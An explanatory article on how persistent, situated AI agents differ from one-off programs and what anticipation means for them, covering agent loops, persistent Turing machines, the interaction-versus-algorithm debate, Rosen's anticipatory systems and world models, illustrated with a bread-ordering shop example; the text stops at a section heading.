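# Anticipation in autonomous agents: how persistent, situated operation differs from one-off computation

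## What changes when a program becomes an agent?

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that repeatedly perceives its environment and chooses actions in pursuit of a goal. A robot vacuum cleaner is an agent, and so is software that watches somebody's email all day and answers the easy messages. Most programs work differently. A compiler, for example, reads source code, translates it and stops, and the next run starts from nothing. People can tell whether a compiler works by checking its output for each input. That isn't enough for an agent, because it keeps running in surroundings that it changes and only partly controls.

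The difference between a program and an agent matters a good deal for anticipation, the use of expectations about the future in deciding what to do now. In *Anticipatory Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a chapter of the *Handbook of Anticipation*, Michael Rovatsos contrasts agents with ordinary AI methods, which people run offline. A person gives such a method a problem, waits for the solution and decides what to do with it. An agent operates persistently in an environment on its designer's behalf. It acts as well as computes, and other agents, with their own spheres of influence, may be acting in the same environment.

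A small shop uses a program to decide how many loaves to order. The shopkeeper wants 40 on the shelf each morning. In the evening she types in the number left over. If it is 12, the program subtracts and prints 28. This is one-off computation because the program receives all its input at the start, gives one answer and keeps nothing for the next run. Now suppose she connects the program to the till and the baker's ordering page and leaves it running. Every evening it reads the stock, places the order itself and records the day's sales, which it can use later. Customers who found an empty shelf on Tuesday go elsewhere on Wednesday. The baker sees the orders grow and raises the price. A rival shop notices the empty shelf and puts out more bread. The arithmetic may be the same, but today's order now affects the stock figure the program reads next week.

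### Two levels of anticipation

Rovatsos distinguishes anticipation at design time, when people work out what the system will meet and how it will behave, from anticipation at runtime, which happens inside the system. His example is AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go. Its makers first trained it to predict human moves, using 30 million positions from expert games, and then had it play millions of games against itself. During a game, AlphaGo rates a possible move by estimating how good the later positions are likely to be, which involves predicting the opponent's replies.

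The designers, by contrast, were anticipating how well the program would play after training. They assumed that the recorded games represented expert play, that self-play had covered most of the situations likely to come up, and that they could judge from results against test opponents how the program would do against a human champion. They also had to decide when it was good enough to stop training.

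Such assumptions are easy to satisfy in Go, because the rules fix the legal moves, chance plays no part, and the program's chosen move always goes onto the board unchanged. The shop has no such guarantees, so whoever writes the ordering program has to assume that demand will stay near 40, that the baker delivers overnight, and that nobody else edits the stock file. The program itself forecasts only tomorrow's sales, if it forecasts anything. Rovatsos observes that designers often rely on assumptions instead of predicting what the system will do, trusting that if its model of the world is right, its reasoning will be right too. He also holds that the more foresight people hand over to a system, the less of its behaviour they can foresee.

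Rovatsos uses two examples to separate autonomy from intelligence. A thermostat works for years with no help beyond somebody setting the temperature, but is hardly intelligent, while a pocket calculator has no autonomy even though it does sums that no human could do. He then proposes a narrower sense of autonomy, in which a system is autonomous only to the extent that its designer has delegated some anticipation to it. In this sense, neither the thermostat nor the nightly subtraction in the shop is autonomous, since anyone who knows the rule each follows can predict what it will do for any input.

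### The agent loop

Theorists describe an agent's situation as a loop. At step t the environment is in some state sₜ, which for the shop includes the loaves on the shelf, the baker's prices and the number of customers who left without bread. The agent receives an observation oₜ, which usually reveals only part of that state. Its history is everything it has observed and done so far:

hₜ = (o₁, a₁, o₂, a₂, …, oₜ)

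A policy, π, is a rule that gives an action for each history, so the agent's next action is aₜ = π(hₜ). The environment then moves to a new state sₜ₊₁, the agent receives a new observation, and the loop repeats. A trajectory is the sequence of observations and actions in one run.

An agent does not fully control how its environment changes from state sₜ to sₜ₊₁. Wooldridge's textbook chapter *Intelligent Agents* (1999) models the environment as a function from the current state and the agent's action to a set of possible next states. If every set has a single member, the environment is deterministic and anyone who knows the function can predict it. Usually the agent has at best partial control, and the same action can have different effects in circumstances that look identical. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (Abel, Bowling and colleagues, 2025) uses probabilities instead of a set,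 and lets the environment's response depend on the whole history, not just the present state.

Neither version shows where the spread of outcomes comes from, so it helps to write the causes out:

sₜ₊₁ = f(sₜ, aₜ, wₜ, bₜ)

Here wₜ stands for events that no agent chose, such as rain or a delivery van that breaks down. The term bₜ stands for the actions of other agents, each of which has a history and a policy of its own. If the state is just the number of loaves left in the evening, and dₜ is the number that customers ask for the next day, the shop's version is

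sₜ₊₁ = max(0, sₜ + aₜ − dₜ)

Demand depends on both kinds of cause, because rain keeps people at home and regulars make up their own minds. If the shop has 12 loaves left, orders 28 more and customers want 35, five remain the following evening. None remain whether customers want 40 or 55, so a program that reads only the shelf cannot tell those two days apart. Wooldridge makes the general point with a thermostat, which receives the same signal whoever is prime minister. That difference doesn't matter for controlling temperature, but the shop's program fails to detect the fifteen customers who went home without a loaf.

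### Memory, feedback, outside events and other agents

Leaving a program running usually introduces four changes at once. They are worth distinguishing because they can occur separately and make prediction difficult in different ways.

A program can have memory without running all the time. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 435 works, defines always-on agents by the state they retain, "regardless of whether they literally run every second". The ordering program would have memory even if it ran for only two seconds each evening, as long as it could read last month's sales. It would have none if it ran around the clock but wiped each order after sending it. The survey contrasts always-on agents with episodic ones, which receive a task, use their tools, answer and reset. A designer can check an episodic agent one task at a time. When an agent retains state,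 handling today's task correctly proves less, because a summary written months ago may outweigh fresh evidence, or a stored password may still open an account that the user meant to close.

A café in Stockholm has faced a real version of the bread problem. In April 2026 Andon Labs, an AI safety startup, gave an agent running on Google's Gemini model $21,000 and put it in charge of the business, with humans serving customers. The agent secured permits and opened accounts with wholesalers competently enough. But *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that on some days it ordered too much bread, and on others it ordered too late and the baristas had to drop sandwiches from the menu. It also bought 3,000 rubber gloves, and canned tomatoes that no dish used. Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs attributed these mistakes to the agent forgetting old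 orders once they dropped out of the model's context window, the limited amount of text it can take in at once. This is an untested guess, and forgetting doesn't obviously explain the tomatoes.

A program has feedback when its outputs affect its later inputs, which engineers call a closed loop. The program doesn't need memory for this. A shopkeeper who orders 40 loaves minus what is left has to check only tonight's shelf, but yesterday's order affects what is on it. A weather-forecasting program may hold decades of records and still run in an open loop, because its forecasts never alter the weather. Abel and colleagues use "plasticity" for how far observations can shape what an agent does, and "empowerment" for how far the agent can shape what it will observe. Plasticity is broader than memory, since a system that reacts only to its latest observation also has it. The forecasting program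 has plasticity but no empowerment, while a shopkeeper who ordered bread by rolling dice would have only empowerment. Abel and colleagues speculate that a system is an agent if and only if it has some of both.

A loop with both memory and feedback can still be entirely predictable. Suppose the bread goes to a hospital kitchen that takes exactly 30 loaves a day. Anyone who knows the ordering rule can then work out the stock for years ahead. Events outside the agent's control remove that predictability. Wooldridge contrasts agents with what he calls functional systems, such as compilers, whose programmers assume that nothing relevant changes while the procedure runs and that the reason for running it stays valid until it finishes. Over several weeks of ordering, either assumption can fail. The bakery might close, or the owner might decide to stop selling bread.

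Unlike rain, a rival shop may react to the program's order. It can learn that the shelf across the road is empty by noon on Saturdays and bake accordingly, and if the program changes its habits, the rival can change again. Abel and colleagues note that, in their notation, swapping actions with observations turns every agent into an environment and vice versa. For the rival, the ordering program is part of the environment. A theorist can therefore include the rival in the function f, and the mathematics still works. But the environment then includes whatever the rival has learned, so its response to the same order in June may differ from its response in March.

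### From the 1990s to Foster's definition

*A Roadmap of Agent Research and Development* (Jennings, Sycara and Wooldridge, 1998) explains that until the 1980s, AI researchers mostly studied abilities such as learning, reasoning and vision in isolation, and expected that combining them into a whole agent would be straightforward. The paper calls a system "situated" if it receives input from an environment through sensors and can act to change that environment. MYCIN, the best-known expert system, was not situated. It advised doctors on blood infections, but a user typed in the facts and a person received the advice, so the program never interacted directly with the patient or anything else in its surroundings.

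By the mid-1990s the word "agent" had become popular and vague. *Intelligent agents* (Wooldridge and Jennings, 1995) reports a remark by the computer scientist Carl Hewitt that the question of what an agent is embarrasses agent researchers, just as the question of what intelligence is embarrasses other AI researchers. The paper offers a "weak notion" of an agent with four parts. An agent is autonomous, meaning it operates without direct intervention and has some control over its actions and internal state. It has social ability, meaning it communicates with other agents. It is reactive, responding in time to changes it perceives, and pro-active, taking the initiative in pursuit of goals.

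Persistence is not on that list, although they do picture an agent as something like a continuously running UNIX process. Franklin and Graesser (1996), in *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?*, made persistence explicit. Their autonomous agent senses an environment and acts on it "over time, in pursuit of its own agenda", so as to affect what it senses later. They tested the definition on a payroll program, which could be said to sense through its input and act through its output. It fails because its output does not normally affect what it senses later, and because it runs once and then sits idle until someone calls it again. The hand-operated bread program comes closer to meeting the definition, because tomorrow's stock figure does depend on today's printout if the shopkeeper acts on it. That loop existed before anyone automated it, and it included a person who could notice an odd number.

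These writers disagree about whether a thermostat is an agent. Franklin and Graesser say it is. Wooldridge counts it as an agent but not an intelligent one. Jennings and colleagues exclude it because it is situated and autonomous but not flexible. The classification matters little, since a thermostat is a closed loop either way, and an open door can stop it from keeping a room warm.

The latest development in this history comes from language models, programs that learn from very large amounts of text and respond to prompts. Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, summarizes the change from program to agent as "a process executes a program; an agent pursues a goal". The paper starts from the difference between a language model and an agent built around it. The model by itself is stateless, meaning that it retains nothing from one prompt to the next.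 The agent runs the model in a persistent loop of perceiving, reasoning and acting, with accumulated memory and tools for interacting with the world.

Foster gives agentic systems four properties. They are persistent, autonomous (they decide when to act) and goal-directed, and they work in open environments, where they have no complete model, written for the task, of what their tools and observations mean. He acknowledges that none of these properties is new. Long-running services persist, background processes act without prompting, planning programs pursue objectives, and distributed systems have long worked in open settings. Autonomy and goal-directedness are also close to items on Wooldridge and Jennings's 1995 list. He sees two things as new, the combination of all four properties in one general-purpose system and the way that system arrives at its behaviour.

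Foster's working definition also has four parts: a goal specification G, a policy generator Π, a memory M and an environment interface E, which is the set of available actions and observations. Π matters most. A lot of older software executes a policy that somebody wrote beforehand. His example is a Kubernetes operator, a program that watches a cluster of computers and applies known corrections whenever the cluster drifts from its desired condition. It persists and acts on its own, but its developer fixed the policy before it ran, so on his definition it is not an agent. The bread program with its subtraction rule isn't one either, however long it runs. If a language model replaced that program, with the instruction to keep the shop stocked with bread without wasting money, the system might order from a second bakery, or write to the first one to ask for a later delivery, even though nobody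 had listed these options.

Foster acknowledges that planning programs have long worked out their own courses of action, and cites Remote Agent, which made plans aboard a spacecraft 25 years ago. But he argues that engineers gave such planners an explicit model of the possible states and of what each action does, whereas a language-model agent has to work out much of that while acting. He treats the difference as one of degree, on a spectrum from fixed procedures through adjustable policies and planners to open-ended generation. He also concedes that the model inside the agent is itself a fixed function while it runs, which leaves open whether an agent does anything that an algorithm could not.

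## Can an agent's behaviour be written as a function from inputs to outputs?

A function assigns exactly one output to each input. The shop's nightly subtraction is a function, since 12 loaves on the shelf always means an order for 28. A policy is also a function, but its input is the whole history of observations and actions, which does not exist until the agent has run. So the answer depends on what counts as the input and when somebody has to supply it. Computer scientists argued about this for years because some believed that interactive systems could do things no algorithm can. Those who believed this were almost certainly wrong, but they had noticed a real limit on what people can know about such a system before it runs.

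### Transformational and reactive systems

David Harel, a computer scientist at the Weizmann Institute, met the team behind the Lavi, a new Israeli fighter aircraft, in late 1982 and soon began advising its avionics engineers. The radar specialists could give him the algorithm for measuring the distance to a target. But Harel (2009) recalls in *Statecharts in the Making* that they had trouble telling him what happened when the pilot pressed a certain button. Somebody would find the answer on page 389 of volume A of a two-volume specification. Harel would then ask whether that was true even with an infrared missile locked on a ground target, and somebody else would find a different answer on page 895 of volume B. By the eighth or ninth such question, even the customer, the air force, didn't know the answer.

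A transformational system takes in data, computes a result and stops, as a program that measures a distance does. The cockpit controls belong to a reactive system, which Manna and Pnueli, in a book on verification, define as one that keeps interacting with its environment instead of computing a final value and terminating. In *On the Development of Reactive Systems* (1985), Harel and Pnueli singled out these systems as particularly hard to describe. "Reactive" is broader here than in Wooldridge and Jennings's list, where it meant responding in time to changes. Here it also covers operating systems and the shop's ordering program.

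A specification of a transformational system can be a table with every permitted input in one column and the correct answer in the other, or a formula that stands for such a table. The cockpit button has no single correct entry, since the same press has different effects in different situations. The ordering program has no final answer either, because it must keep running to keep the shop supplied with bread. Its owner can instead write down which sequences of events she will accept. She might require that the program never send a second order before the baker has answered the first, and that it send nothing once she has pressed the stop button. Under the first rule, "order, answer, order" is acceptable but "order, order, answer" is not, although both contain the same events. Temporal logic can express such rules exactly. *Verification of Concurrent Programs* (Manna and Pnueli, 1981) introduces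 it as a tool for reasoning about sequences of states.

Harel found that the Lavi engineers already thought in modes. They told him, for example, that a button switched the aircraft from air-ground to air-air mode, but only if the radar was not locked on a ground target. A mode, or state, records the part of the history that still matters, so nobody has to list every possible flight up to that moment. But the number of combined states grows exponentially, and Harel nested states inside one another to keep his diagrams, which he named statecharts, readable. An air force pilot who had never seen a state diagram studied one on the blackboard for a couple of minutes and correctly pointed out a misplaced arrow.

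Even a complete list of permitted sequences doesn't record when a system makes a choice, as Baeten, Luttik and van Tilburg explain in *Reactive Turing Machines* (2011). Suppose the baker's website lets the shop either confirm or cancel after placing an order. A faulty version picks one button at random when the order arrives, and only that button works. Both versions allow the sequences "order, confirm" and "order, cancel" and no others, but on the faulty site a shop that wants to cancel gets stuck half the time.

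### Persistent Turing machines

The standard model of transformational computing is the Turing machine, which Alan Turing described in 1936. It has a finite set of rules and a tape divided into squares. At each step it reads one square, can rewrite it, and moves along the tape. Baeten and colleagues list three assumptions behind the model: all the input is on the tape at the start, the computation terminates, and the output is on the tape at the end. According to the Church–Turing thesis, a Turing machine can compute any function that a person could work out by following fixed rules with pencil and paper.

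Goldin, Smolka and colleagues (2004), in *Turing machines, transition systems, and interaction*, altered this model to allow for interaction. Their persistent Turing machine has an input tape, a work tape and an output tape, and it runs in rounds. At the start of a round the environment puts some input x on the input tape. The output tape is blank, and the work tape holds whatever the last round left there, m. The machine then runs like an ordinary Turing machine until it halts, leaving an output y and new contents m′ on the work tape. For the next round the environment supplies a new input, which may depend on y, and the machine starts with a blank output tape but keeps m′. If the machine makes no random choices, each round computes a function

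f(x, m) = (y, m′)

The work tape is blank before the first round, and the rounds go on forever. If the computation in some round never halts, a special symbol counts as the output of that round and every later one. The machine's behaviour is therefore a stream, an infinite sequence of pairs (x₁, y₁), (x₂, y₂), and so on. Goldin and colleagues treat two machines as equivalent if they can produce the same set of streams.

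The shop's program fits this model if x is tonight's stock, y is the order, and m is last night's stock. Suppose the program normally tops the shelf up to 40 loaves, but tops it up to 50 if the shelf was empty the night before, because some customers probably went home without bread. On Tuesday evening there are 12 loaves left. If there were 5 on Monday, the program orders 28, and if there were none on Monday, it orders 38:

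f(12, 5) = (28, 12)

f(12, 0) = (38, 12)

Both histories are possible with the same customers. In both, the shelf held 40 loaves on Tuesday morning and people bought 28, leaving 12. A table with one row for each stock figure cannot describe this program, because the row for 12 would need two different orders.

Goldin and colleagues proved that the retained tape makes a difference in general. Goldin, Smolka and Wegner had already given the proof in a workshop paper in Aceto and Panangaden's *Preliminary Proceedings of the 8th International Workshop on Expressiveness in Concurrency* (2001). The proof compares persistent machines with "amnesic" ones, which begin every round with a blank work tape. A persistent machine can imitate any amnesic one by wiping its own work tape at the start of each round, so proving the difference only requires finding a persistent machine that no amnesic machine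 can match.

They used a machine called a latch, which outputs the first bit of its previous input, or a 1 in the first round, when there is no previous input. If it receives 1, 0, 0, 1, it outputs 1, 1, 0, 0. If an amnesic machine could produce exactly the latch's streams, it could receive 0 and output 0 in the third round, as the latch does here. Because an amnesic machine begins every round with a blank work tape, it could also output 0 on receiving 0 in the first round. But the latch's first output is always 1, so no such amnesic machine exists. This argument covers machines that make random choices. A shorter argument works for machines that don't. The latch receives 0 in both the second and third rounds but outputs 1 and then 0, while an amnesic machine would have to give the same output both times.

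The shopkeeper could use a table again if she typed in last night's figure along with tonight's. This works for any machine whose output depends on a fixed number of past inputs, but some machines depend on more. In *The Turing machine model extended with interaction*, Erkens describes an answering machine that Goldin and colleagues used as an example. The command "record" adds a message, "play" returns all the messages so far, and "erase" deletes them. What "play" returns may depend on a message from any number of rounds ago, so the input has to be the whole history. A table of whole histories soon becomes too large to write out. If the shelf starts every day with 40 loaves, a single week allows 41⁷ sequences of stock figures, or about 195 billion. A short rule can cover all those rows, which is why people write programs instead of tables.

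The theorem compares machines that keep their work tape with machines that wipe it. It does not show that a persistent machine can compute a function that an ordinary Turing machine cannot. An ordinary machine that receives all the latch's inputs so far can easily compute the latch's next output. Goldin, Smolka and Wegner considered a version of this objection, in which a machine receives the entire infinite stream of inputs beforehand, outputs a 1 and then copies the first bit of each input. They replied that the environment generates the inputs as it goes along, so nobody can know them in advance.

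### Wegner's argument and its critics

Peter Wegner of Brown University had claimed much more boldly in 1997 that interaction is more powerful than algorithms. One of his examples was driving home from work. A driver has to respond to traffic, but an algorithm, as Wegner used the word, receives no input from its surroundings while it runs. His "interaction machines" are Turing machines with added input and output actions, and he argued that no Turing machine could match their behaviour.

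Wegner's formal argument was about the input. A Turing machine starts with a finite tape, but an adversary in the environment can always go on to supply something that isn't on that tape. There are also too many infinite input streams to list one after another, even with an alphabet of two symbols. Wegner also described a machine that merely repeats whatever it receives. He held that even this machine has richer behaviour than Turing machines, because it can mimic any Turing machine by relaying that machine's output. In the same way, a person who knows nothing about chess can play two masters at once, white against one and black against the other, and be sure of half the points by passing on each master's moves.

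The adversary shows that no tape prepared in advance covers everything that might happen, but it is much less clear that this has anything to do with computing power. The echoing machine is about as simple as a program can be, and the masters choose all the chess moves. It also handles all those unlistable streams with one finite set of rules, so the number of possible inputs is no evidence that a machine can do more than an ordinary program.

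Prasse and Rittgen (1998), in *Why Church's thesis still holds*, replied that Wegner's definition of computability differed from the classical one, and that his machines still compute only the functions that Turing machines compute. They described a machine that repeatedly accepts a number and returns its square. Goldin, Smolka and Wegner later objected that this machine remembers nothing between inputs, which is true, but keeping a work tape doesn't add any new functions either. Aaronson, in *The Toaster-Enhanced Turing Machine*, called the whole claim a simple misunderstanding. His title refers to the fact that a Turing machine can't make toast, which doesn't limit what it can compute.

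Ekdahl criticized Wegner's argument in 1999 and compared attacking the Turing machine to challenging the second law of thermodynamics. Cockshott and Michaelson (2007) quote the comparison in *Are there new models of computation* and agree that the burden of proof is heavy. They would want to see, for example, a problem that no Turing machine can decide but that a new system can, on a device that could physically be built. Wegner's examples do not show this. They add that Turing, in his 1950 paper on machine intelligence, imagined a computer holding a typed conversation with a person and saw no need for a new class of machine.

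Cockshott and Michaelson base their main argument on the teletypes of Turing's day, which could punch keystrokes onto paper tape and read tape in place of a keyboard. Suppose people teach a computer by typing to it, and a teletype records every keystroke. At the end of the computer's working life, they give the tape to an identical computer with the same starting program. The second computer passes through the same states and produces the same outputs. Cockshott and Michaelson therefore call the difference between typed and taped input "essentially trivial". They also show how to make an ordinary three-tape Turing machine persistent by changing its rules so that, instead of halting, it returns to its starting state and reads more of the input tape. The result is still a Turing machine, except that it never stops. This shows that interaction doesn't require a new kind of machine, but it leaves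 open where the next stretch of input comes from.

In *Beyond the Turing Limit*, Wiedermann and van Leeuwen (2001) agreed with Wegner about how much computing had changed, but disagreed about what interaction achieves. They argued that interaction alone only extends computation from finite strings to infinite ones. To exceed the Turing limit, a system needs "advice", a table of outside information that has one entry for each input length and need not be computable. In their example, entry n is the program of length n that runs longest on its own text before halting. To find out whether another program of length n ever halts on its own text, a machine runs the two side by side. If the program from the table halts first, the other will never halt. The machine's extra power comes from the table, since no ordinary Turing machine can settle this question for every program.

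Their real-world counterpart to advice is the unplanned replacement of hardware and software while a system keeps running, as happens on the internet. It is doubtful that any actual upgrade supplies uncomputable information. In a finite time a machine can consult only a finite part of the table, and a programmer who knew those entries could have put them into an ordinary program at the start. The behaviour of the shop's program after a future update is hard to foresee simply because nobody has written the update yet.

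### What a recording leaves out

The recorded-tape argument works for the shop as long as the copy starts with the same program and memory as the original, and the tape holds everything that reached the original, including clock readings and any random numbers. Given last year's tape, the copy will then send last year's orders. A finished run is therefore an ordinary computation from one long input to one long output, and Wegner's claim about computing power fails. Wegner, Eberbach and Burgin later offered a new proof of the claim in *Computational Completeness of Interaction Machines and Turing Machines*, this time with several interacting components. Martin, Magnaudet and Conversy (2022) complain in *Modelling interactive computing systems* that the debate became fixed on whether interactive models reduce to Turing machines, a question that does not explain how a computer reacts to outside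 events.

The tape is less useful if somebody changes the program. Suppose that on Tuesday the original program found 12 loaves and ordered 28, and the shop then sold 35, so the tape gives 5 as the stock on Wednesday evening. A revised program reads the same 12 and orders 38. In the real shop, 15 loaves would have been left on Wednesday, but the tape still gives 5, and from then on the revised program is responding to stock figures that resulted from different orders. Replaying a recording turns a closed loop into an open one, because the program's orders no longer affect its later inputs. A recording can therefore show what a program does with a given series of inputs, but not which inputs a different program would have brought about.

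Before the first run there is no tape. With the hospital kitchen's fixed demand, people could still work out the whole tape in advance despite the feedback, because the agent and its environment then form a single ordinary computation. With real customers, the tape also depends on the weather and on the rival across the road, and nobody can calculate those from the program. Even a perfect list of rainy days would not help much. Because of feedback, a forecaster would also need to know how the rain and the program's own orders combine to produce the next stock figure.

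Cockshott and Michaelson concede something close to this. They imagine a computer with a blank disk and a startup chip that holds 2¹⁹ bits, about 64 kilobytes. If the program on the chip takes no input, everything it ever writes to the disk or sends out contains at most 2¹⁹ + 1 bits of information, however long it runs, because the chip's contents and one bit for the state of the blank disk fully describe that output. Once the computer reads a keyboard or a network, this limit no longer applies. They grant Wegner's distinction "some practical validity" insofar as it matches this difference between machines with and without input. After a year of trading, the shop program's memory would likewise contain facts about its customers that no study of the original program could have revealed. A closed machine can still be hard to predict. Turing proved that no general method can tell whether an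 arbitrary program will halt, even when the program and all its input are known.

Watching a system for a long time doesn't fully make up for the missing tape either. Goldin, Smolka and Wegner describe two persistent machines that output only ones and zeros and ignore their input. The first picks a whole number at random in the first round, outputs ones while it counts down from that number, then outputs zeros forever. The second usually does the same, but in the first round it may instead be set to output ones forever. The machines are not equivalent, because only the second can output ones forever. But each can produce every finite record that the other can, so an observer who has seen a million ones in a row still can't tell which machine produced them.

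## What does it mean for an agent to anticipate?

The theoretical biologist Robert Rosen gave the best-known definition in his 1985 book *Anticipatory Systems*. An anticipatory system contains a model that predicts the future of the system, its environment or both, and how the system changes now depends on those predictions. Suppose the shop's program reads on Thursday evening that there will be a street festival on Saturday, and predicts that customers will want 70 loaves that day instead of 40. The program is anticipating in Rosen's sense if it orders extra bread on Thursday because of this prediction, but only reacting if it waits until the shelf is empty on Saturday to order more.

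This can sound as if Saturday caused something to happen on Thursday. Ekdahl, Astor and Davidsson (1994), in *Toward anticipatory agents*, even write that such a system "lets future states affect its present states". But the order depends on a prediction, which the program computes on Thursday from what it already has. If M is the model, hₜ the history so far and a an action that the program might take now, the prediction for k steps ahead is

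ŝₜ₊ₖ = M(hₜ, a)

The hat marks an estimate. The calculation doesn't use the real state, sₜ₊ₖ, so Thursday's order stays just as large if rain cancels the festival on Saturday. Since the prediction comes from the history, an anticipatory agent still has a policy like any other agent. The model has to run faster than the world, because a forecast is only useful before the events it predicts.

Ekdahl, Astor and Davidsson wanted to build agents on Rosen's idea. In their architecture, a reactive part responds directly to what the agent perceives. A second component runs a model of the agent and the relevant part of its surroundings ahead of time, and adjusts the reactive part if the model predicts trouble. In the shop, the reactive part would be the nightly subtraction from 40. The predictive component would calculate that this leaves the shelf empty on festival day, and change the 40 to 70. The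 subtraction keeps working while the slower calculation runs. This was the simpler of two designs. A complete model of the agent would have to describe the model itself and whatever consults it, and Ekdahl and colleagues thought the problems of language raised by their fuller design would be very hard to solve.

### Four kinds of anticipation

*Internal Models and Anticipations in Adaptive Learning Systems* (Butz, Sigaud and Gérard, 2003) classifies anticipation by what an agent predicts and what the prediction influences. The four kinds are implicit, payoff, sensory and state anticipation. The shop's program could have any of them.

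An agent with implicit anticipation makes no predictions. The original program tops the shelf up to 40 loaves, which suits the next day only because the shopkeeper knew roughly how much bread people buy.

With payoff anticipation, the agent predicts how well each action will turn out, but not what will happen. The program could record the average profit for each order size on each day of the week and choose the size with the highest average for that day. It might learn to order 55 loaves on Saturdays without representing customers, leftover bread or anything else that explains the profit.

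Sensory anticipation affects how the agent handles its input. Suppose the program predicts that about ten loaves will be left tonight, but the stock file lists 300. The program could treat the 300 as a typing error and request a recount. The prediction affects the order only indirectly, by changing which stock figure the program uses to calculate it.

With state anticipation, the agent predicts future states and bases its choice of action on them. For each order it might place, the program would estimate how many loaves will be left and how many customers will go home without one. This helps a great deal when something new happens. If the baker announces that he will close on Monday, the program can add a day without deliveries to its model and order double for Sunday, even if it has never done so before. A program that relied on the profit table would have to lose a day's sales before it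 learned to do this, because the table has no entry for a Sunday before a closed Monday.

People also use "anticipation" in a weak and a strong sense. In the weak sense, an agent anticipates if its behaviour suits what is going to happen, whether or not it has an explicit model. The strong sense requires a model, as Rosen's definition does. The weak sense is too broad, since it covers nearly everything that works, including thermostats. But a sharp line between the two senses may be artificial. *Anticipation in Autonomous Systems* (Christensen and Hooker, 2000) describes anticipation that starts out vague, implicit and tied to its context, and becomes explicit as a system builds models to manage its interactions with the world.

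### A robot that simulates before it acts

*Towards an Ethical Robot* (Winfield, Blum and Liu, 2014) describes a small wheeled robot, called A, with built-in state anticipation. A had to cross an arena of 220 by 180 centimetres without entering a virtual "hole" 60 centimetres square. Every half second, a program called the consequence engine simulated about 30 possible moves, following each for ten simulated seconds, and predicted what would happen to A and to any other robot nearby. The simulator ran about 600 times faster than real time, so it could simulate 300 seconds between decisions.

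The robot then had to choose between the predicted outcomes. Winfield and colleagues explain their rule with the example of a person walking towards a hole, and score danger from 0 (safe) to 10 (fatal). If the robot stands still or turns left, it scores 0 but the person falls in and scores 10. If it turns right, the robot and the person bump into each other and both score 4. When the robot's choice makes no difference to the person, it does whatever is safest for itself. Otherwise, it takes the action that is least dangerous for the person, so here it turns right.

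The experiment had three sets of trials. In the first, robot A was alone in the arena and avoided the hole every time. The second added a robot that stood in for a human and drove straight at a hole it could not detect. In every run, A left its path, intercepted the other robot and then went on to its goal. In the third, two robots headed for the hole at once from the same distance. Over 33 runs, A saved one of them 16 times, both 3 times and neither 14 times.

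A had enough time to save at least one robot. In a blog post, Winfield (2014) explains that A sometimes "dithers", meaning that it starts towards one robot, detects the danger to the other almost immediately, and turns. In reply to a reader, he conceded that A has no mind to make up, but said that it does change its decision. Noise contributed a lot to its successes. Because the robots never started at exactly the same place and time, the engine sometimes detected one danger first, and A was already on its way before the engine detected the other.

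The engine correctly predicted that both robots were about to fall in, but the dithering seems to have come from its wrong predictions of A's own behaviour. The engine simulated each move as if A would carry it through, when in fact A chose again every half second and nothing in the rule favoured finishing a rescue it had started. A model of the surroundings can be accurate and still give bad predictions if it leaves out how often the agent will reconsider.

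### Can a computer have a model at all?

Winfield and colleagues wrote A's world model themselves, and A could not adapt it if the arena changed. Bertil Ekdahl, who had worked on the 1994 architecture, came to think that computers could never do better than this. *Anticipation, Induction, and Learning* (Ekdahl, 2001) distinguishes description-based anticipation, in which a system follows algorithmic rules about its surroundings, from model-based anticipation, in which it has a conception of its surroundings that it can reason about. A system can form such a conception only by induction, or generalizing from experience. Ekdahl holds that no algorithm can capture this process, and concludes that computers cannot have models of their surroundings or learn.

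No program can learn every possible pattern, since for any program that predicts whether the shop will sell out tomorrow, we can describe a world in which the opposite always happens. The program may still be able to learn in a more regular world. The shopkeeper can learn, even though her predictions would also fail in a world that always did the opposite of what she predicted.

Robots also do what the conclusion rules out, at least on an ordinary reading. *Anticipation in robotics* (Winfield and Hafner, 2018) describes robots that use anticipation to learn to control their own bodies. *Endowing Artificial Systems with Anticipatory Capabilities* (Pezzulo, Butz and colleagues, 2008) surveys fourteen case studies, some of which involve this kind of learning. One system, SURE REACH, controlled an arm with three joints. By first moving the arm at random, it learned which posture follows from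 each combination of present posture and motor command. It could then reach a target, steer around an obstacle and compensate for a broken joint. Another system caught a plastic toy fish that moved along a circular path. About half a second passed between the camera image and the arm's movement, so the system learned to predict where the fish would be and aimed the arm there.

If a model is something an agent can learn from experience and use to predict the effects of its actions, these systems had models. Ekdahl could reply that neither system has a real conception of arms or fish. That may be so, but then his claim is irrelevant to what computers can predict.

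### Must a competent agent have one?

The term "world model" is now very loose. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that people apply it to learned simulators, video generators and several other things, and that a world model need not capture every aspect of the environment. Here the term means any internal representation that a system can use to predict the effects of actions.

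In 1970 Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published a theorem titled *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*. A regulator keeps a system steady, as a thermostat does with a room's temperature. The title is a much stronger claim than the one they proved. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) points out that the theorem shows, under several strong assumptions, that an agent which makes its environment as orderly as possible must have a deterministic policy, one that always gives the same action in the same state. Conant and Ashby count that policy as a model, but it might give the same action in every state. Given the hospital kitchen's fixed demand, for example, a program that orders 30 loaves every evening keeps the stock perfectly steady. Perhaps the number 30 reflects a fact about the kitchen, but nobody could use this program to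 find out what would happen if it ordered 20.

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, thought that internal models mostly hinder robots. In *Intelligence without Representation* (1991), he argued that a robot should use the world as its own model, and look again instead of consulting an internal copy that may be out of date. He built robots without a central map, in layers that linked sensors to motors. One layer steered away from obstacles, another made the robot wander, and a third sent it towards distant places.

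The bread program already follows Brooks's advice in one respect, by reading the real shelf every evening. If somebody steals three loaves, the next order replaces them, and the program needs no model of theft. But it can't tell from the shelf that the bakery will close on Monday. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that agents trained without an explicit model now handle a wide range of tasks, much as Brooks expected. They also cite growing evidence that such agents learn models anyway, inside their networks, and they set out to prove that general agents must learn them.

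### What an agent's choices reveal

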